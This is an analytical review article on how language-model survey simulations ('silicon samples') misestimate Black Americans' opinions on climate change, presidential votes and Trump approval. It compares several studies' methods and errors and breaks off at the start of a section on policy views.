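# Underrepresentation of Black Americans in language-model simulations of political and environmental opinion

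## How language models are asked to answer for Black Americans

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Since the early 2020s, social scientists and market researchers have used them to imitate respondents to opinion surveys. The researcher describes a person to the model, asks a survey question and treats the reply as that person's answer. The description is called a persona, the answers the model gives using it make up a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents is often called a silicon sample.

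Simulated respondents appeal to researchers largely because they are fast and cheap. For an early experiment in *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) spent $29 on model fees to recreate a survey about how Americans describe the two parties. Researchers also hope to test questionnaires on models before fielding them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) note in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that another hope is to probe the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit. Black Americans are an obvious candidate for this use because a national poll of 1,000 people may include only about 100 of them.

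Published comparisons of simulated answers with those of real Black Americans have found errors in opposite directions. Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, found that GPT-4 underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, found that six models on average overestimated Black respondents' climate concern. Understanding why these findings differ requires some knowledge of how the simulations work and what researchers mean by an error.

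### From a survey record to a simulated answer

The procedure starts with real people. Kim and colleagues took the December 2024 wave of a national climate survey, drew 1,000 of its 1,013 respondents at random and dropped 22 who had answered "don't know" to any of 20 questions. That left 978 people, 105 of them Black and non-Hispanic. For each person the researchers turned the survey record into a few sentences giving age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether the person was religious. Then they added a question. For an invented respondent, the result looks roughly like this:

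> You are a 52 year old Black, non-Hispanic female with some college education and a household income of $50,000–$99,999. You consider yourself moderate and identify as Democrat. You live in the South. You are religious.
>
> How worried are you about global warming? (1 = not at all, 2 = not very, 3 = somewhat, 4 = very)

The researchers instructed the models to reply with only a number. They asked each of the 20 questions separately, repeating the persona every time. Running all 978 personas on six models should produce 117,360 answers. Unlike the human respondents, the models had no "don't know" option.

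Other teams use different methods. Argyle and colleagues wrote their personas in the first person. For voting, they gave the model an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for, rather than asking it to pick an answer. They then measured the probability of each candidate's name coming next and counted anything above 0.50 for the Republican as a Republican vote. Some personas also include covariates, which are facts beyond demographics. A summary of the Lee study by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2024) describes two versions of the prompt. One gave basic demographics, with an opening such as "You are a Black female aged between 30-44". The other added information on how important global warming seemed, how often people discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew of the scientific consensus. Kim and colleagues deliberately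 left such facts out, arguing that they come close to giving the model the answer. Where no individual records exist, *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) proposes drawing invented people from a group's overall demographic make-up.

Polls reach some kinds of people more easily than others, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some for more than others. A researcher has to account for these weights before comparing any answers with the country at large. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) explains that the Pew Research Center adjusts its panel to match the population on race by education and party by race, among many other things. The natural way to weight a silicon sample is to give each simulated respondent the weight of the real person behind the persona. If neither set is weighted, the real and simulated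 answers can still be compared with each other, but neither describes the American public.

The last step is to set the simulated answers beside the real ones. The survey of real people then serves as the benchmark.

### Why the backgrounds come from a real survey

It might seem simpler to ask a model what Americans think. The trouble is that the text in its training came from internet users, who do not mirror the population. Argyle and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability. Let V be an answer (a vote, say) and B a background, meaning a combination of traits such as race, age and party. The overall chance of an answer is then

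P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

P(B) is the share of people with background B, and P(V | B) is the chance that someone with that background gives answer V. A model trained on the internet learns some version of both, but its P(B) is skewed. In silicon sampling, the researcher instead takes the backgrounds from a representative survey and uses the model only for P(V | B).

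The estimate then depends on P(V | B) being right for each group, not just overall. Suppose that 90% of Black respondents and 60% of everyone else support some policy, and that Black respondents are 12% of the population. True support is 63.6%. A model that reproduces both groups' views exactly, but simulates a population that is only 5% Black, would give 61.5%. If the share is corrected to 12% but the model puts Black support at 75%, the result is 61.8%. The second error lowers the national figure almost as much as the first, and careful sampling will not remove it.

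The model needs what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output mirror those in real groups. They set four minimum conditions. People should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, and readers should be able to infer the persona from the response. The response should also follow naturally from the persona in form and content, and the relationships among traits, opinions and behaviour should match those in human data. The researchers set no numerical pass mark and did not expect the model to reproduce particular individuals.

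They also warned that prompting a model to answer as a group does not guarantee a faithful picture of that group, so researchers must check fidelity for each subject and group they study. The paper's encouraging results, including 94% to 97% agreement with Black respondents' presidential votes, make that warning easy to overlook. Because Black Americans vote overwhelmingly one way, matching their votes is weak evidence that a model can reproduce their views on carbon dioxide.

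### Four different errors

"Underrepresentation" can refer to at least four things going wrong, and a silicon sample can suffer from one without the others.

The most familiar is a wrong group average. Researchers measure it with the signed error, the simulated figure minus the human one, so that a negative number means the model underestimates. Signed errors have an awkward property, which two lines of invented figures show:

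- Black women: 70% worried in the survey, 80% in the simulation, signed error +10 points
- Black men: 74% worried in the survey, 64% in the simulation, signed error −10 points

With equal numbers of women and men, the average for Black respondents is 72% in both the survey and the simulation. The mean signed error is zero because the errors for women and men cancel, but the mean absolute error, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 10 points. Errors can also cancel in the topline, the result for the whole sample. If Black respondents are 11% of a sample, underestimating their result by 9 points lowers the topline by only about one point, and overestimating everyone else's by slightly more than one point cancels that change.

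Kim and colleagues rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1, so their signed errors are on that scale rather than in percentage points. If the woman in the persona above answered 3 on the four-point worry scale, her score would be 0.67. If the model answered 4 for her, its score would be 1 and the error would be +0.33. In their study, a positive error means that the model's answer was more pro-climate than the person's.

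A model can also match a group's average while getting many individuals wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 Black respondents are worried. A simulation could also produce 80 worried people, but by simulating all 20 unworried respondents as worried and 20 of the worried ones as unworried. The group figure would be exactly right, but only 60 of the 100 simulated answers would match the real respondent's. This may not matter to a pollster who wants a percentage, but it should matter to anyone predicting what particular people will do.

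Simulated groups often contain much less disagreement than real ones, an error that researchers call flattening. The review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reports that several studies found simulated answers more uniform than real ones, particularly for marginalized groups, and that the field has no standard way to measure variety within a group. Kim and colleagues' data include an extreme case, for all races together. On a question about what causes global warming, the human answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.28, while those from the model Llama-3 had one of 0.11, because the model gave nearly every persona the same answer.

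The last error concerns differences among Black Americans, such as those between women and men or between liberals and conservatives. A model may exaggerate these differences as well as flatten them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. Exaggeration and flattening can occur together because, when a trait almost entirely determines the simulated answers, people who share the trait sound alike and people who differ on it sound further apart than they are.

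A silicon sample can match the human percentages on every question and still contain unrealistic respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one, relative to the distance between real people. A score of 1 means that the silicon sample does as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On a 2024 election survey, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37 in the main test. A crude generator that drew each answer separately from the human percentages scored 1.25, better than all six models. The test covered many kinds of demographic group and not Black respondents in particular, but the results are a reason for caution about any silicon sample checked one question at a time.

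### The benchmark surveys

Most of the human answers in this research come from three surveys. Yale and George Mason universities have run Climate Change in the American Mind since 2008, usually twice a year. It surveys roughly 1,000 or more adults about global warming, using an online panel that recruits by random sampling and lends computers to people without internet access. The American National Election Studies, the standard academic source on voting and partisanship, began in 1948 and had about 5,500 respondents in 2024. The Cooperative Election Study, a yearly online survey run by a consortium of university teams, has around 60,000 respondents in election years, including several thousand Black Americans, far more than the other two.

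Survey benchmarks are imperfect measures of opinion, and their results can change considerably with the wording of a question. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 said global warming is mostly human-caused. Four months later, Kennedy and Pula found 48%, using a question that also let people say they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming. A silicon sample that produced 53% would be too low compared with the first survey and too high compared with the second.

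### What real surveys show about Black Americans

Black Americans are generally more concerned about climate change than the country as a whole. Brookings' *Black voters are more concerned about climate change than the national average* draws on a September 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 88% of Black voters were at least somewhat concerned, against 78.4% of all voters. Only 1.4% of Black voters were "not at all" concerned, against 8.4% of all voters. But Black voters were slightly less likely to choose "very" or "extremely" concerned. Because their answers clustered in the middle of the scale, a model that simply raised the level of concern for every Black persona would miss the pattern, even if it got the direction right. In a separate survey, from the Climate Advocacy Lab's *Poll*, 66% of Black adults and 53% of white adults called climate change a major problem.

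The gap between Black voters and all voters depends on the question. In the Brookings poll, 50.7% of Black voters thought the government was doing too little about climate change, slightly below the 53% for all voters, but only 8.1% thought its response was too strong, compared with 19.5% of all voters. Concern also varied by gender in the climate survey that Kim and colleagues used. Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men, while White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same race.

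Party is the trait most likely to mislead a model, because Black voters are far more uniform in party than in ideology. In a 2024 Pew study, 83% of Black registered voters identified with or leaned toward the Democratic Party, and 12% the Republican Party. In Pew's figures for 2019, about four in ten Black Democratic voters called themselves moderate, a quarter conservative, and fewer than a third liberal.

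That distinction matters for climate questions. Kennedy and Pula found that in March 2026, 87% of liberal Democrats said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 66% of moderate and conservative Democrats. The gap by education was wider, from 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree to 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Pew did not split these figures by race, but a model that treats Black Democrats as liberals would be wrong about the ideology of most of them, and would probably also overstate how many attribute warming mostly to human activity.

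## Simulated views on global warming: two studies with opposite average errors

The two studies that reached opposite conclusions about Black Americans' climate opinions both used the survey Climate Change in the American Mind. Lee, Peng and colleagues posted *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *PLOS Climate* in August 2024. Kim and colleagues posted their study in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

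The designs differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Lee and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Survey waves | 2017 and 2021 | December 2024 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma-3 |
| Persona | Demographics, with and without climate covariates | Demographics, ideology and party, without climate covariates |
| Main measure | Share of simulated answers that match real ones | Size and direction of the error over 20 questions |
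| Error for Black respondents | Underestimate, even in the best condition | Overestimate relative to White respondents |

### Lee and colleagues: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Lee and colleagues ran each model twice on each survey wave, once with demographics alone and once with demographics plus the covariates on importance, discussion and scientific consensus.

About 73% of American adults believe that global warming is happening, according to the summary by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. Lee and colleagues found that the models, when given only demographics, estimated that nearly everyone does. Adding the covariates brought the simulated figures much closer to the survey, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

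The researchers saw similar patterns for worry and for beliefs about what causes global warming. In the 2021 comparison on worry, GPT-4 without covariates produced a larger share of "very worried" people than the survey or any other version of the simulation, and GPT-3.5 without covariates produced the largest share of "somewhat worried" people. According to the preprint's abstract, the models could reproduce presidential votes well but struggled with global warming unless the persona included relevant covariates.

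With covariates, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 53% to 91% across the beliefs and attitudes tested, according to the published abstract. On whether global warming is happening, its best accuracy was 85% when the only options were yes and no, and fell to 75% when the researchers added "don't know". These two figures come from Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, a hostile news article that quotes the paper.

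These percentages are less impressive than they seem. If 73% of people believe in global warming, a program that answered "yes" for every persona would be right 73% of the time without using any information about anybody. An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better. The 85% figure has to be compared with a higher baseline, because leaving out the people who don't know raises the share of believers among those who remain.

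Lee and colleagues found an underestimate for Black Americans that persisted even in the best-performing condition, GPT-4 with covariates. Accounts of the study differ on which opinion GPT-4 underestimated. The preprint's abstract mentions worry about global warming, while the published abstract refers more loosely to "global warming opinions". The sentence that Splinter quotes from the article itself is about belief that global warming is happening, as is the George Mason center's summary. Belief is therefore safer to cite. The abstracts and the summary give the direction of the error but not its size, so they can support claims only about the direction.

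Lee and colleagues' simulations underestimated Black Americans' belief in global warming when personas included covariates, but probably overestimated it when they did not. Suppose a model made 98% of the simulated public believers, and 11% of that public was Black. Even if every disbeliever were Black, about 82% of the Black simulated respondents would still be believers. If the few disbelievers were spread across races, or were mostly White conservatives, nearly all the Black simulated respondents would be believers. Some real Black Americans doubt that global warming is happening or are unsure, so the model would then overestimate Black belief.

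### Kim and colleagues: six models and 20 questions

Kim and colleagues ended up with 113,642 pairs of simulated and real answers. For each pair they calculated the signed error, and then they used regression to work out which traits went with higher or lower errors. In outline, the regression was:

signed error = gender + age + race + ideology + education + income + region + religiosity + question + model

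Each coefficient compares one group with a reference group while holding the other listed traits constant. The reference groups are White respondents for race, men for gender and moderates for ideology.

The coefficient for Black respondents was +0.030 (standard error 0.013, 95% range roughly 0.005 to 0.055). That is how much higher the models' signed error was for a Black respondent than for a White respondent of the same gender, age, ideology and so on. It does not measure the average error for Black respondents.

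The difference arises because the models more than doubled a gap that also appears in the survey. In separate regressions on the real and simulated answers, Black respondents scored 0.025 higher on climate concern than comparable White respondents in the survey and 0.055 higher in the simulations.

The supplement shows that, across the whole sample, the models' simulated average was more pro-climate than the real one on 16 of the 20 questions. On the four-point worry scale, for example, the simulated average was 3.02 and the real one 2.75. The largest excess was on how often people discuss global warming. Since the models were generally too high, and higher still for Black respondents, they probably overestimated Black respondents' concern in absolute terms, not only relative to other respondents. Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their discussion, describing the overestimation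 of Black subgroups as consistent.

The direction of the models' errors varied by question. Survey respondents expected global warming to harm the United States sooner than simulated respondents did. The models also differed from one another, which an average over six models hides. On whether global warming is happening, scored from 1 (most sceptical) to 3 (least sceptical), the survey average was 2.59 and Gemma-3's was only 2.02. Llama-3 gave a 3 for all 977 personas it answered for, so it could not underestimate belief in any group, including Black Americans.

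#### How large is 0.030?

If each question is rescaled by its own range, as Kim and colleagues describe, a coefficient of 0.030 is about a tenth of a point on a four-point question.

The numbers in the supplement suggest a different scale, with answers to four-point questions divided by 5, the range of a six-point scale. Real answers to the worry question had a standard deviation of 1.03 points. Dividing by 3, the range of its four-point scale, would give a variance of about 0.118, but the supplement lists 0.0425, which is the result of dividing by 5. The variances for the other four-point questions also match division by 5. If the regressions used this common scale, as seems likely, 0.030 is equivalent to 0.15 of a point on every question.

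This doesn't change the direction of the result or the comparison between groups, and the difference between Black and White respondents is small either way. But readers should be careful when converting the coefficients into answers. The supplement also lists answers as high as 6 on questions with only three or four options, so some invalid replies seem to have stayed in the data.

#### Party is missing from the regression

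The personas included both ideology and party, but the regression controlled only for ideology. Kim and colleagues left party out because the two are related and ideology is the usual choice in research on climate opinion.

Omitting party from the regression matters most for Black respondents, because so many Black moderates and conservatives are Democrats. When the regression compares a Black moderate with a White moderate, it is often comparing a Democrat with someone who may well be a Republican. If the models respond too strongly to the word "Democrat", the coefficient for Black respondents will include some of that effect.

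The +0.030 may thus be partly or even mainly an error about party. Kim and colleagues do not report a version of the regression that would separate the effects of race and party. The distinction does not affect whether simulated Black opinion is too high, but it is important for anyone trying to fix the problem, because removing race from the persona would not help much if the model is giving too much weight to party.

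#### Less variety, but stronger stereotypes

The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones on 19 of the 20 questions, and their variance was 27.9% lower on average. On whether scientists agree about global warming, their variance was about half that of the real answers. The one exception was whether the government should regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant, where the simulated answers varied slightly more.

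Pooling the six models hides how much this loss of variety differed between them. The standard deviations in the supplement imply that GPT-5's answers had about a fifth less variance than people's, while Llama-3's had about four-fifths less. These figures cover respondents of all races, so they do not show how much variety the models removed among Black Americans.

Kim and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of the overall pattern as compression, in which models overstate the concern of less concerned groups and understate that of more concerned groups. In the survey, after adjusting for other traits, very liberal respondents scored 0.292 above very conservative ones. The simulated gap was 0.351, a fifth larger, whereas compression would have narrowed it.

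After the regressions account for differences between questions and between models, the listed traits explain about 23% of the variation in people's answers and 38% of the variation in simulated ones. The simulated respondents vary less overall, and a larger share of their variation follows their demographic labels. In a more extreme case outside climate research, *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks and up to about 67% of the simulated variation.

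### Black women and Black men

Across all races, women in the survey scored 0.043 higher than men on climate concern. Simulated women scored 0.021 higher than simulated men, so the simulated gender gap was too small.

The gender gap ran slightly the other way among Black respondents in the survey, with men giving the more pro-climate answers, but the models tended to give women the more pro-climate answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Black respondents alone, the coefficient for women was +0.042. Like the coefficient for race, this is a relative measure. It means that the signed error was 0.042 higher for Black women than for Black men, which would be consistent with the models overestimating both.

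The +0.042 estimate also has a standard error of 0.030, so the data are compatible with no gender difference. The estimate applies specifically to moderates, because the regression allows the gender difference to vary with ideology. There is stronger evidence that the gender pattern differs between Black and White respondents. In a regression on the full sample, the error for women relative to men was 0.073 higher among Black respondents than among White respondents, with a standard error of 0.023.

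Kim and colleagues use this gender pattern to explain the earlier result. They write in their discussion that the models underestimate Black men and overestimate Black women, so the average for Black Americans depends on how many of each are in the sample. The rest of their paper does not support this explanation. Their chart of subgroups shows that the models overestimate most Black subgroups, and they write earlier in the same discussion that this happens regardless of how concerned the subgroup really is.

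A rough calculation also goes against it. Call the average error for White respondents W. The average for comparable Black respondents is then W + 0.030. If half of them are women, and the error is 0.042 higher for women than for men, the averages are:

- Black women: W + 0.051
- Black men: W + 0.009

The models would have underestimated Black men's pro-climate views on average only if W were below −0.009. W is much more likely to be positive, because White respondents make up two-thirds of the sample and the models were too pro-climate for the sample as a whole. If W is positive, the models slightly overestimated Black men's pro-climate views and overestimated Black women's by somewhat more.

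The study finds a large underestimate for one group of Black men, those who call themselves very conservative. Their signed error was about −0.22, while the error for very conservative Black women was close to zero. The paper describes "Black conservative men" as the most underestimated group in the data, but this is too broad, because the error for Black men who call themselves conservative rather than very conservative was 0.071 higher than for Black moderates.

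Such a sharp reversal between neighbouring categories is suspicious. Only 89 people of any race in the sample were very conservative, so they must have included very few Black men. Kim and colleagues did not preregister their analysis or correct for multiple comparisons, and they say that all the findings should be treated as exploratory. The −0.22 is therefore a poor basis for planning a campaign.

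### What happens when the persona gets shorter

Kim and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the details in the persona. They drew five random samples of 100 respondents and simulated them again with progressively shorter descriptions. The figures below are differences in signed error. A positive number in the last column means the error was higher for Black respondents than for White ones.

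| Persona | Women minus men | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.117 | +0.148 |
| Without ideology | −0.135 | −0.020 |
| Without ideology or region | −0.129 | −0.010 |
| Without ideology, region or education | −0.118 | +0.003 |
| Gender, income and age only | −0.130 | – |
| Gender and income only | −0.143 | – |
| One trait only | +0.135 | −0.076 |

The figures for the full persona are about five times as large as the −0.021 and +0.030 in the main regression, as expected if this table counts answer points and the regression rescales a six-point range to run from 0 to 1. It is therefore safer to compare the signs of the figures across the two analyses than their sizes.

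The gender result changes sign, from +0.135 when the persona says only that someone is female to −0.021 in the main regression. Kim and colleagues attribute this to race, arguing that the models underestimate White women and overestimate Black women, which a test that mentions only gender cannot detect. In their table, however, the sign changes as soon as the persona includes income, before race is added, and the result then barely changes as the researchers add more traits. A simpler explanation may be that a bare label such as "You are a female" produces unusually stereotyped answers, and almost any further detail prevents them.

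The race result is less stable, and it bears more directly on the disagreement between the two studies. With the full persona, the signed error is higher for Black respondents than for White ones. The difference nearly disappears when ideology is removed, and when the persona includes only race, the error is lower for Black respondents. The same models answering the same questions can therefore appear to overestimate or underestimate Black respondents relative to White ones, depending on what else is in the prompt.

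That fits the suspicion that the models' overestimate for Black respondents has a lot to do with politics. It also means that a simple audit could mislead. An auditor who told a model only that a person was Black would conclude that it made the gap between Black and White Americans too small, and might correct for that. The correction would widen the gap in a full simulation, where it is already too large.

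A random sample of 100 people from this survey would include only about 11 Black respondents, and repeating the draw five times does not add new people to the survey. The negative figures compare Black respondents with White ones, so they do not prove that the models underestimated Black respondents' concern in absolute terms.

### Why the two averages point in opposite directions

The covariates most likely explain the opposite errors. Lee and colleagues report their underestimate for GPT-4 with covariates, which Kim and colleagues deliberately left out. The earlier study's demographics-only condition is the closest match to the later study. In that condition, the models predicted that nearly everyone believes in global warming, so they probably overestimated belief among Black Americans. The two studies may therefore not disagree when compared under similar conditions.

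Covariates might make the figure for Black Americans too low if, for instance, a model predicts that someone who rarely talks about global warming doubts it. This mechanism is a guess. The evidence is stronger that the persona's contents can change the direction of the error, because it comes from both studies.

Differences between the models could also have contributed. The four smaller models that Kim and colleagues tested have between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and behaved quite differently from one another. Lee and colleagues used only OpenAI's models. Nobody has published a test of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same Black respondents with the same two kinds of persona, so it remains possible that the newer models simply make a different error.

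Still, an older model does not always underestimate Black Americans' climate views. *Random Silicon Sampling* used GPT-3.5, one of the two models in the Lee study, to simulate answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies. One question asked how much climate change was affecting severe weather or temperatures in the United States. Among Black respondents, 42.2% of real people and 45.5% of simulated ones answered "a great deal". Among White respondents, the figures were 36.2% and 21.3%.

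GPT-3.5's estimate was about 3 points too high for Black Americans and 15 points too low for White Americans, so a real gap of 6 points between the two groups became a simulated gap of 24. The personas included ideology, party, church attendance and interest in politics, but nothing about climate change. The model exaggerated the difference between Black and White respondents, as Kim and colleagues also found, but it did not tend to overestimate everyone's concern, perhaps because the question was about the weather and offered five levels of effect.

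The same test shows why a model's treatment of a group shouldn't be judged from a single topic. The researchers compared the simulated and real percentages using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. On climate change, the divergence for Black respondents was 0.14, the third-lowest among 23 overlapping groups. Averaged over ten topics, it was 0.63, the highest of all. Checking only the climate question would have made GPT-3.5 look unusually good at simulating Black Americans.

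The tendency to give pro-climate answers persisted as models improved. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, answered a question about how concerned they were about climate change. Every model chose "extremely" or "very" concerned in all 100 attempts. In the human survey used for comparison, 49% of people chose one of those answers, and 26% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. The comparison is not about Black Americans, but it suggests that the near-universal belief Lee and colleagues saw was not limited to the two old models they tested. The results of a simulation therefore depend on how far the persona shifts the model's answers from this default.

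The survey year is a weaker explanation. Lee and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics alone produced too many believers in global warming in both 2017 and 2021. The passage of time could turn an underestimate into an overestimate only if the models' answers became more pro-climate or real concern among Black Americans fell considerably by December 2024. Neither study shows such a fall. The year may have affected the size of the error, but there is no particular reason to think it reversed the direction.

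The difference in measures doesn't explain much of the contradiction either. Lee and colleagues relied on accuracy, which counts how many simulated answers match the real ones but doesn't show the direction of the error. Kim and colleagues used the signed error. The studies wouldn't contradict each other if the earlier one had reported only accuracy, but it also reported that GPT-4 produced too few Black believers in global warming.

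The opposite errors are more likely to come from what each team measured than from how they measured it. Kim and colleagues' average covers 20 questions, only one of which is about whether global warming is happening. The other topics include worry, expected harm, government policy and how often people hear about global warming in the media. A model could underestimate how many Black Americans believe global warming is happening and still overestimate their support for clean energy. Kim and colleagues do not give separate results for Black respondents on each question, so their average of +0.030 cannot confirm or refute the earlier finding about belief.

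The mix of men and women would have to differ enormously between the surveys to matter. Even if the difference of 0.042 is taken at face value, moving from a sample of Black respondents that is half women to one with no women would lower the average error by only 0.021. Both teams used nationally representative waves of the same survey, so the proportion of women would not differ by anything like that much.

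### Evidence since 2025

Neither result appears to have been directly replicated for Black Americans. Researchers published more work on language models and climate opinion in 2026, but mostly on other questions. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests whether models can predict, across 125 countries, people's estimates of how willing others in their country are to give 1% of their household income each month to address climate change. A model could predict those estimates well and still misjudge the views of every racial group in the United States.

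Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested three models on 11 interventions from climate psychology. As their title suggests, a simulation that reproduces people's current views may still mispredict how they would respond to a message. This is a separate problem for anyone who hopes to use simulated respondents to design a campaign.

A fairly simple experiment would settle the disagreement. Researchers could run the same models on one survey wave, with and without the three covariates, and report the signed error for Black respondents on each question. They could also include party in the regression and offer "don't know" as an answer in half of the runs. If the covariates are responsible, adding them while keeping everything else the same should change the error on belief from positive to negative.

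## Errors in simulated votes, presidential approval and policy views

Party is a very strong predictor of how most Americans vote for president and whether they approve of the one in office, but a weaker predictor of their views on housing, trade or pollution. If language models rely heavily on party, as the climate results suggest, they should simulate Black Americans' votes well and their policy views less well. The published tests mostly fit that expectation, but most researchers report only the size of the errors, so the direction is clear for only a few outcomes.

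### Votes for president

Argyle and colleagues simulated votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Their personas came from the American National Election Studies and included race, party, ideology and church attendance. GPT-3's answers matched the real votes of Black respondents more often than those of White respondents in all three years, which makes it look better at simulating Black Americans. The appendix to the paper gives a second measure, Cohen's kappa, on which the ranking reverses:

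| Election | Black respondents: votes matched | Black respondents: kappa | White respondents: votes matched | White respondents: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 97% | 0.31 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 2016 | 96% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 2020 | 94% | 0.49 | 89% | 0.78 |

Kappa takes account of the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

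A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when the model does no better than chance and 1 when every answer matches. When nearly everyone in a group votes the same way, chance agreement is very high. The 2012 figures for Black respondents imply that it was about 96%, so GPT-3 could beat chance by at most 4 percentage points, and it did so by a little over one. Among White respondents in 2020, chance agreement was about 50%, and GPT-3 reached 89%.

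Argyle and colleagues warn that kappa becomes unreliable when almost all the votes go to one candidate, so a low kappa doesn't prove that GPT-3 simulated Black voters poorly. But assuming that every Black respondent voted Democratic would have been about as accurate as GPT-3. For 2020, the published figures imply that this assumption would have been right for between 90% and 97% of Black voters, and GPT-3 was right for 94%.

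Argyle and colleagues do not report signed errors by race. For the whole sample, GPT-3's Republican share was about 1 point too low in 2012, 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. The match rates for Black respondents limit how large the error for that group could be. If 97% of individual votes match, the simulated and real Republican shares can differ by at most 3 points. The error for Black voters was therefore at most about 3 points in 2012, 4 in 2016 and 6 in 2020, in either direction.

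Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024), in *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to simulate votes in 2020 and matched 96% of Democrats' choices and 90% of Republicans'. The model was considerably less accurate when simulating opinions on immigration, gun control, abortion, climate change and services for same-sex couples. Qi and colleagues suggest that party and ideology alone predict these opinions less well than they predict votes.

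### Feelings about parties and ideological groups

A model can predict a vote correctly and still badly misjudge how strongly people feel, because a vote is only a choice between two candidates. In 2023, a team of political scientists tested this with GPT-3.5, using personas copied from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They generated 30 simulated respondents for each real one and had the model fill in "feeling thermometers", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

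Every overall simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a lenient standard because individual ratings vary so widely. Splitting the results by race and party showed that simulated partisans were too extreme in their feelings about liberals, conservatives and the two parties, typically by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans.

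The result for Black Republicans complicates the idea that models shift Black Americans to the left. The party label seems to have outweighed everything else in the persona, moving Black Democrats to the left and Black Republicans to the right. If race had driven the model's answers, Black Republicans should have come out too moderate. Because far more Black voters are Democrats than Republicans, the average for the whole group would still move left.

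The team also ran regressions on the real and simulated ratings to see how each varied with age, race, party and other traits. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. These figures cover every trait in the persona, not only race. The simulated coefficients for ideology matched the real ones most closely.

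The simulated ratings also varied too little, which can mislead anyone using them to plan a survey. A researcher relying on them would conclude that 33 interviews are enough to detect whether partisans have grown more hostile to each other since 2012, but would need nearly ten times as many based on the real data.

These errors also changed over time. When the team repeated a simpler version of the prompt in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, the warmest and coldest ratings had both moved towards the middle. The same wording therefore produced less extreme simulated partisans than it had three months earlier.

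### Approval of Donald Trump

The clearest signed error for Black respondents as a group comes from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, conducted through an online panel. Verasight therefore has a commercial interest in simulated surveys doing badly, which is a good reason to check its conclusions against academic work but does not make its figures wrong.

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared the answers of 1,500 adults in a June 2025 Verasight survey with simulated answers for the same people. Each persona included the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. GPT-4o-mini did best of the several OpenAI models Morris tried, ahead of GPT-5 and o3, which OpenAI released while Morris was preparing the report.

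Among Black respondents, 85% of the simulated answers expressed disapproval of Trump's performance as president, compared with 70% of the real ones, a signed error of +15 points. For the whole sample, disapproval was 60% in the simulation and 55% in the survey, an error of +5 points.

Morris does not give the number of Black respondents. A representative sample of 1,500 would include roughly 180, so chance might explain several points of the gap but probably not all of it. If Black respondents made up 12% of the weighted sample, the error in simulating their answers would by itself have added 1.8 points to the overall figure, more than a third of the total overestimate.

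The simulated figure of 85% is also close to the 83% of Black registered voters who were Democrats or leaned Democratic in the 2024 Pew study. A model would produce a similar figure if it had nearly every Democrat disapprove of Trump and nearly every Republican approve. But some actual Black Democrats approve of Trump, and others have no firm view. The survey allowed "don't know", which 3% of the whole sample chose, but the model almost never gave that answer.

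Morris concludes that models disproportionately assign left-wing positions to Black respondents. The approval figure fits that conclusion, but it comes from one question about one politician. The errors for other groups were not all in the same direction. Among people whose race was recorded as "other", the model put disapproval of Trump at 40%, when the real figure was 60%.

The model simulated about 20% of Trump's real opponents as approving of him and about the same share of his real supporters as disapproving. These figures cover all races together, and the two errors partly cancel in the overall approval rate.

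### Policy views

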